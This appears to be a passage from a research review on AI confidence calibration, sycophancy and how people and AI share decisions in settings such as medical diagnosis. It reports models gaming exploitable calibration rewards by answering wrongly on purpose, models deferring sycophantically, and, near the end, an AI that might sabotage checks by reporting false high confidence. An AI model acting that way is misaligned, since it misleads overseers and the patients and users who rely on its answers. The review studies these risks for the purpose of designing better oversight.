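1. The model reasons about a question, then writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1.
2. A program compares the answer with the known right one and sets a to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The model receives the reward

   R = a − (q − a)²

4. Training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely, and the process repeats with new questions.

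The first term pays for being right, and the second is a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right, and any other confidence lowers the reward. When they are equal, the reward is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

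Suppose a model reads a lung scan that has a 70% chance of showing cancer:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| Cancer | 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| Cancer | 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| No cancer | 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Nonsense | 0% | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row matters because a model can make its confidence perfectly accurate by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0%. Under the Brier penalty alone, that would be the best policy, since it would score 0 while an honest "cancer, 70%" would lose 0.21 on average. The point for a right answer removes this incentive.

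Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that the reward becomes exploitable if the penalty has more than its original weight. With twice the weight, a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.12 on average by giving that answer and honestly stating 30% confidence. It would do better by giving a nonsense answer with 0% confidence. They also show that models trained with exploitable rewards sometimes learn to answer wrongly on purpose.

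Tan and colleagues also connect this method with the exam scoring of Kalai and colleagues. A model could take the exam at every possible threshold t, answering whenever its stated confidence is above t. If the examiner then averages the scores, giving each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t), the result is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. Other weights also reward honesty but punish overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Designers could choose weights that make a model err towards caution where a confident mistake would do more harm.

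Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They compared it with the same model trained only to be right:

| | Trained only to be right | Trained with the confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 37 points | 3 points |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
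| Six other sets of questions: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 46 points | 21 points |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The figures for ordinary training match those of a model that states 100% confidence almost every time. With the penalty, calibration became very good on familiar questions but remained poor on unfamiliar ones.

For a pair, the gain in discrimination matters more than the gain in calibration. The reward encourages discrimination because a model that always stated its average accuracy would lose reward on every question that was easier or harder than average. The model may already have had much of the information needed for discrimination. On the familiar questions, the token probabilities of the ordinarily trained model had an AUC of 0.72, slightly higher than the AUC of the stated confidence of the model trained with the penalty.

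These results come from benchmark questions, so they don't show whether people make better decisions with the retrained model. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

### Training against a simulated listener

A reward for accurate percentages doesn't govern tone, detail or length, all of which affect readers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore trained models on how a listener reacts to the whole answer:

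1. For each of 10,000 trivia questions, a language model (the speaker) writes ten answers in full sentences that express its confidence.
2. A program checks which answers are right.
3. The program deletes the answer itself from each text, leaving the hedges, tone and supporting details.
4. A second model (the listener) reads what is left and estimates how likely it would be to accept the answer. An estimate above the median counts as acceptance.
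5. The program compares answers to the same question. It ranks right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected as equally good. Right answers that it rejected come next, and wrong answers that it accepted come last.
6. Training makes the speaker more likely to write the better text in each pair.

With the simulated listener, the AUC of acceptance rose by 21 points on average across three base models. The researchers then showed five people answers from one of these models, Mistral-7B, as if they came from a teammate in a trivia game. They left out questions whose answers people already knew.

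| People's decision | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 31 | 30 |
| Rejected a right answer | 6 | 7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 32 | 17 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 10 | 24 |

People made the right decision on 52% of answers before the model was trained and 69% after. The model was right equally often before and after, so the improvement came from how it presented its answers. Part of the improvement probably came from refusals, since the trained model gave no answer to about a quarter of the questions in the automatic test, compared with under 1% before training.

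Five people is a very small sample, and they had no answers of their own to compare with the model's. The training also made the model sound authoritative in a way that some people may find rude. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it added "Duh" to a correct answer given with 100% confidence.

### When the model receives the advice

In a conversation, the person can also try to change the model's answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a judge-advisor experiment in which a language model, instead of a person, received the advice. The model chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, agreed or disagreed, or they withheld the other model's answer. The first model then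 gave a final answer.

A language model has no memory of an earlier answer unless its input includes that answer, so the researchers could test it without any memory of its first choice, which is impossible with a human participant. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, changed its answer 13% of the time when its first choice was shown and 33% of the time when it was hidden. Showing the first choice raised the model's confidence in that choice by about 21 points, although it added no information about the city.

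Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% sure of its first answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the odds should fall from 4 to 1 to 12 to 7, which leaves Gemma 63% sure. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37%, so it would switch answers. Agreement raised its confidence only slightly more than it should have.

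Unless its initial confidence was above 77%, Gemma usually changed its answer when an adviser disagreed, even if the adviser was no more accurate than a coin toss. GPT-4o also stuck to answers it could see and overreacted to disagreement.

In an ordinary conversation the first answer stays visible, and the two biases partly cancel out. After disagreement, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average about 9 points too high when that answer was visible and 30 points too low when it was hidden. A model that seems stubborn may therefore still give each objection too much weight.

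The adviser in that experiment was supposedly another model. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, told newer models that the user, or a source described as reliable, believed an answer that contradicted the model's own. That answer was right in half the cases.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the reliable source's answer |
|---|---|---|
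| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 gave in to users less often, but it also ignored most of what reliable sources told it, including corrections it needed. Counting only how often a model gives in to users would miss this problem. When the researchers instructed models not to defer to users, the models also adopted fewer answers from reliable sources.

Researchers call deference to a user's mistaken beliefs sycophancy, and often explain it as an attempt to win approval. Shapira and colleagues found little support for this explanation. The models gave in about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer. Models seem to treat a bare assertion as evidence and give it too much weight. Being able to state informative confidence doesn't keep a model from giving in. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to be more confident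 when it was right, yet it was extremely susceptible to explicit contradiction, while Gemini 3 Pro was stable.

### A person who is wrong and sure

Suppose the doctor with the 100 scans tells the AI her opinion first, and then accepts whatever it answers. Alone, the AI gets 80 right, and of their 30 disagreements it is right on 20 and the doctor on 10. If the AI gives in on a share s of these disagreements, regardless of who is right, then

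joint accuracy (in scans out of 100) = 80 − 20s + 10s = 80 − 10s

The pair would get about 78 right at Opus 5's rate of 21%, and about 72 right at Sonnet 5's rate of 78%. Both results are between the doctor's accuracy and the AI's.

The pair can do worse if the doctor is surest when she is wrong, as people were on Koriat's misleading questions, and the AI gives in mainly when she sounds sure. If the AI gives up 15 of its 20 right answers but only 3 of its 10 wrong ones, the pair gets 68 right, fewer than either would alone. How often this happens is unclear. Kumaran and colleagues varied the adviser's stated accuracy, which isn't the same as how sure a person sounds about one case.

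The doctor may not notice the problem, because she sees only an AI that agrees with her. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models what happens when users underestimate an AI's tendency to agree with them. Suppose two doctors estimate the width of a tumour at 14 mm and 17 mm, and the AI's own estimate is 15.5 mm. If the AI shifts its estimate by 2 mm in the direction each doctor leans, it tells the first 13.5 mm and the second 17.5 mm. Doctors who knew about the shift would subtract it and move closer together. If they don't know and each moves halfway to the estimate the AI gave them, they end up at 13.75 mm and 17.25 mm. They are then further apart than before, and the AI appears to support each of them.

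The simplest precaution is to ask the AI before telling it what she thinks. If she has information the AI lacks, such as an old scan showing the same shadow, she should share it without her conclusion. The AI can then revise its answer because of the evidence, and she can still learn something from whether it agrees with her.

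## Who should make the final decision

A doctor who asks for the AI's answer before giving her own opinion still needs a way to settle disagreements. She can decide herself after seeing what the AI thinks. The hospital can instead let the AI decide and send her only the cases where it is unsure. It can also collect the two judgments separately and call in a second doctor when they differ. Each arrangement asks something different of confidence:

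| Arrangement | What the AI's confidence must do | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides after seeing the AI's answer | Separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones | Read that confidence correctly and compare it with their own |
| People get only the AI's doubtful cases | Pick out cases on which people are more accurate than the AI | Judge those cases well |
| A second person breaks ties | Nothing | Judge the case well without seeing the AI's answer |

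The maximum-confidence rule also combines separate judgments, but it relies on confidence in every disagreement.

### The record when the person decides

Most experiments have let the person make the final decision, and on average the human and AI pairs have done worse than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the pairs. On average, pairs did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

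When people were better alone, pairs beat them by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, pairs fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used the same procedure for three tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still less than the AI alone. They identified birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

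Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. That average probably mixes AIs whose confidence was informative with AIs whose confidence was misleading, so it doesn't contradict Li and Steyvers's finding that it helps when an AI's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots, but the pattern has held since. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) describe how AI agents review experiments with generative AI and keep the review up to date. By October 2026 the review covered 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs did 0.35 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although other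 features of those experiments could explain this. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody caught.

People working with an AI sometimes do better than the AI alone, as they did with GPT-4o in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026). GPT-4o raised people's performance by 24 percentage points on average, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 16. The paper attributes success to drawing useful answers out of the AI and checking them for errors, rather than passively adopting them.

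### Letting a second person break the tie

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the usual advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the case independently.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without the AI's help, and that answer is final.

At least one person therefore supports every final answer.

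Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. In each dataset, people had judged cases both with and without AI advice. The researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged a case without advice, applied the procedure, and compared the pairs' accuracy with that of people who had seen the AI's advice. In some datasets, that advice included the AI's confidence.

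The tie-breaking procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points on average. Compared with advice that came with an explanation, it did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a set of hotel reviews on which people alone were right 51% of the time, so the tie-breakers were almost guessing.

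The difference comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements:

| Disagreement | Share of all cases | Right after AI advice | Right after a tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right, the first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong, the first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answers, as research on discounting would predict. This protected them from the AI's mistakes but made them miss most of its useful corrections. In 100 cases, they would correctly settle about 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements, while tie-breakers would correctly settle 21.

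Copying the AI every time would also get 21 right. On these averages, the procedure improves on advice mainly by raising accuracy to the AI's level, and it doesn't show complementarity. But the results varied between datasets. The procedure raised accuracy further where people with advice already did better than the AI alone, and narrowed the gap where they did worse.

### Why people with advice did worse

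Berger and colleagues explain the result with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Here "yes" means following the AI when it disagrees. The hit rate (HR) is how often people follow it when it is right, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is how often they follow it when it is wrong. Then

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

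where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell good advice from bad. A positive c means that they tend to reject advice whatever its quality.

People with advice had a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20%, which gives a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63. They were poor at recognising good advice and too reluctant to take any. Tie-breakers didn't see the AI's answer, but the same calculation can be applied to how often their choices matched it. Their d′ was 0.48, hardly better, and their c was −0.31. They chose the AI's answer in 64% of disagreements, compared with 29% for people with advice, which helped because the AI was right in most disagreements.

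People with advice could do about as well by following the AI more often, but they couldn't do much better without improving their d′. With a d′ of 0.43, they would settle only about 21.5 of the 34 disagreements correctly, even with the best possible c. With a d′ of 1.5, they would settle about 27 correctly. The AI's confidence could raise their d′ if it were informative and people used it well. A tie-breaker who never sees that confidence can't benefit from it, so advice from an AI that discriminates very well might beat the procedure.

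The model correctly predicted which arrangement would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. Its results also suggest that the remedy depends on the task. On hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time, so people only needed to follow it more. On book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, advice could match the procedure only if people became much better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

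### When a tie-break beats the AI alone

Suppose that each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and that all three make their errors independently. The procedure's accuracy is then

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the tie-breaker sides with the person. In the third, the first person is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the AI.

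If people are 70% accurate and the AI is 77% accurate, the terms are 53.9%, 11.3% and 16.2%, so the procedure is right about 81% of the time, which is better than either party alone. If the AI is 95% accurate, the terms are 66.5%, 2.5% and 20.0%, so the procedure is right about 89% of the time, which is 6 points below the AI alone.

With the more accurate AI, the procedure lowers accuracy because it overrules the AI whenever both people disagree with it. If two people have independent evidence, as the doctor and the AI did, and each is right 70% of the time, they are right 84% of the time when they agree. Overruling the AI therefore improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than 84% of the time. To improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time, both people would have to be right more than 81% of the time.

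Shared errors make it harder for a tie-breaker to beat the AI. If errors were independent, tie-breakers would be about equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, but in the ten datasets, tie-breakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when the AI was wrong. In the lung scan example, the doctor and the AI disagree on 30 of the 100 scans, and the AI is right on 20 of those 30. A second doctor must get more than 20 right to beat the AI. At her usual 70% accuracy, she would get 21 right, giving a joint accuracy of 81%. But each of these scans has already misled either a doctor or the AI. If that makes her only 60% accurate on them, joint accuracy falls to 78%.

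*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, models the effect of such overlap. The procedure does best when people and the AI are similarly accurate and their answers aren't too strongly correlated. It does worse than the AI alone when the AI is more accurate than people and everyone's answers are highly correlated.

The procedure also requires more human work than advice does. A second person had to judge about a fifth to a half of the cases, depending on the dataset, while people with advice worked without a colleague. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgments independent. Compared with a majority vote of three people, though, the procedure needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments in the companion paper's six datasets and was up to 10 points more accurate.

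Who breaks the tie also matters. When the second person was a high performer, accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher than with AI advice, depending on how good the first person was, but it was 1 to 3 points lower when the second person was a low performer. A hospital could therefore reserve its senior doctors for cases where a colleague and the AI disagree. Unlike the people in these datasets, those doctors would know about the disagreement, which might change how they judge the case.

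Larger groups can also benefit when people and AIs make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Groups that combined several people and several AIs were the most accurate.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A hospital could save more of its doctors' time by letting the AI decide whenever its confidence is above a threshold. Compared with using the AI for everything,

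gain in accuracy = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

The AI's confidence score has to meet fewer requirements when it is used to choose which cases go to a person than when it accompanies advice. Nobody has to interpret the score, and it need not be calibrated, because the hospital can use past cases to set the threshold below which a person decides. But passing on low-confidence cases improves accuracy only if people are more accurate than the AI on those cases. It is not enough for the AI to be less accurate on them than it usually is.

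*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this arrangement and the usual advice on the same task. Participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true and could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers had calibrated its probabilities.

| Who decided | Right |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People, after seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
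| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its help | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its probability | 74.9% |

The only arrangement that beat the AI alone was sending people only the statements the AI was unsure about. When the AI's probability was 50%, people who saw that probability were still right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, people would have done better by copying it. The researchers attribute this shortfall almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information rather than distrust of the AI. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its probability was 50%.

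Showing people the AI's probability on the doubtful statements barely helped, since a probability near 50% gives little information. Asking people for their confidence wouldn't have helped much either. A program that made the best use of both people's stated probabilities and the AI's would have been right 75.3% of the time.

Where law or policy requires a person to decide every case, showing them the AI's probability is worthwhile because it raised accuracy by 3.4 points. Agarwal and colleagues found that a three-level signal, in effect "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true", worked as well as the exact probability.

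### Human oversight of AI

Developers rely on people to check AI output for errors and harmful behaviour, and use their verdicts to train and evaluate models. As the output grows longer and more complex, people increasingly have to judge answers they couldn't easily have produced themselves, and they may need help from an AI to do it.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people and an AI fact-checker judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's language model, were accurate. The fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave its most common verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people.

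The researchers then kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the people's verdict on the other 280 sentences. People were right on 71.3% of those sentences and the AI on 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, higher than people or the AI achieved alone. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which may have made it look slightly larger than it was.

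They also tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, by showing different parts of its work to different groups:

- **Search results and quoted evidence, without a verdict.** People became more accurate when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help) and no less accurate when it was wrong.
- **The AI's verdict with its confidence.** People did worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong, which is over-reliance. The AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning had the same effect, with or without the confidence.
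- **The verdict alone.** This caused no reliable over-reliance.
- **Two opposing arguments.** These caused no over-reliance but didn't help either, perhaps because people ignored so much text.

The AI's confidence was never above 62% on these sentences. People could see that it was low, but they still followed wrong verdicts.

When several people judged each doubtful sentence using the evidence, their majority verdict was right 84.5% of the time, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more practised people, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

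AI help can also remove the corrections that make human oversight useful. Shi and colleagues showed people three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason but no stated confidence. Committees' overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when tested alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this drop. The help may not explain all of it, because the researchers didn't assign people to the conditions at random.

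Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each task into smaller questions and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. This worked for some factual questions but not for detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

Their results also show that sending doubtful cases to people fails when people find those cases even harder than the AI does. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was among its lowest, it was right 37.7% of the time and people without help were right 28.4% of the time, so sending all of these questions to people would have lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker, by contrast, was unsure about sentences that people could still judge fairly well.

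### What people can add as AI improves

More accurate AI leaves people fewer errors to correct. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o as the fact-checker. The best arrangement would send people far fewer statements than before, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They assumed that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

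Some studies make people's potential contribution look larger than it usually is. In Shi and colleagues' tests, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, but the researchers had excluded tasks on which their screening model scored 70% or more. Even where people could correct many errors, someone would have to know which answers to send to people for review.

Jain and colleagues give reasons to keep people involved even when an AI is more accurate on average. The AI may have unexpected weak spots, and people may be harder to fool with answers designed to exploit a judge's weaknesses. On questions about what people want, people's own judgments help define the right answer. An AI might also learn to sabotage the checks, so developers shouldn't rely entirely on AI checkers unless they can monitor them well.

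If an AI might sabotage the checks, its confidence is a poor way to choose which answers people review, because it could hide a harmful answer by reporting high confidence. An honest but confidently wrong AI causes the same problem by accident. People therefore need to check a random sample of the confident answers too. Suppose a hospital's AI has been right on 98% of the scans it decides alone. A random sample of 200 of those scans should then contain about four mistakes. If doctors find 15, the hospital should stop relying on its current confidence threshold for letting the AI decide alone.
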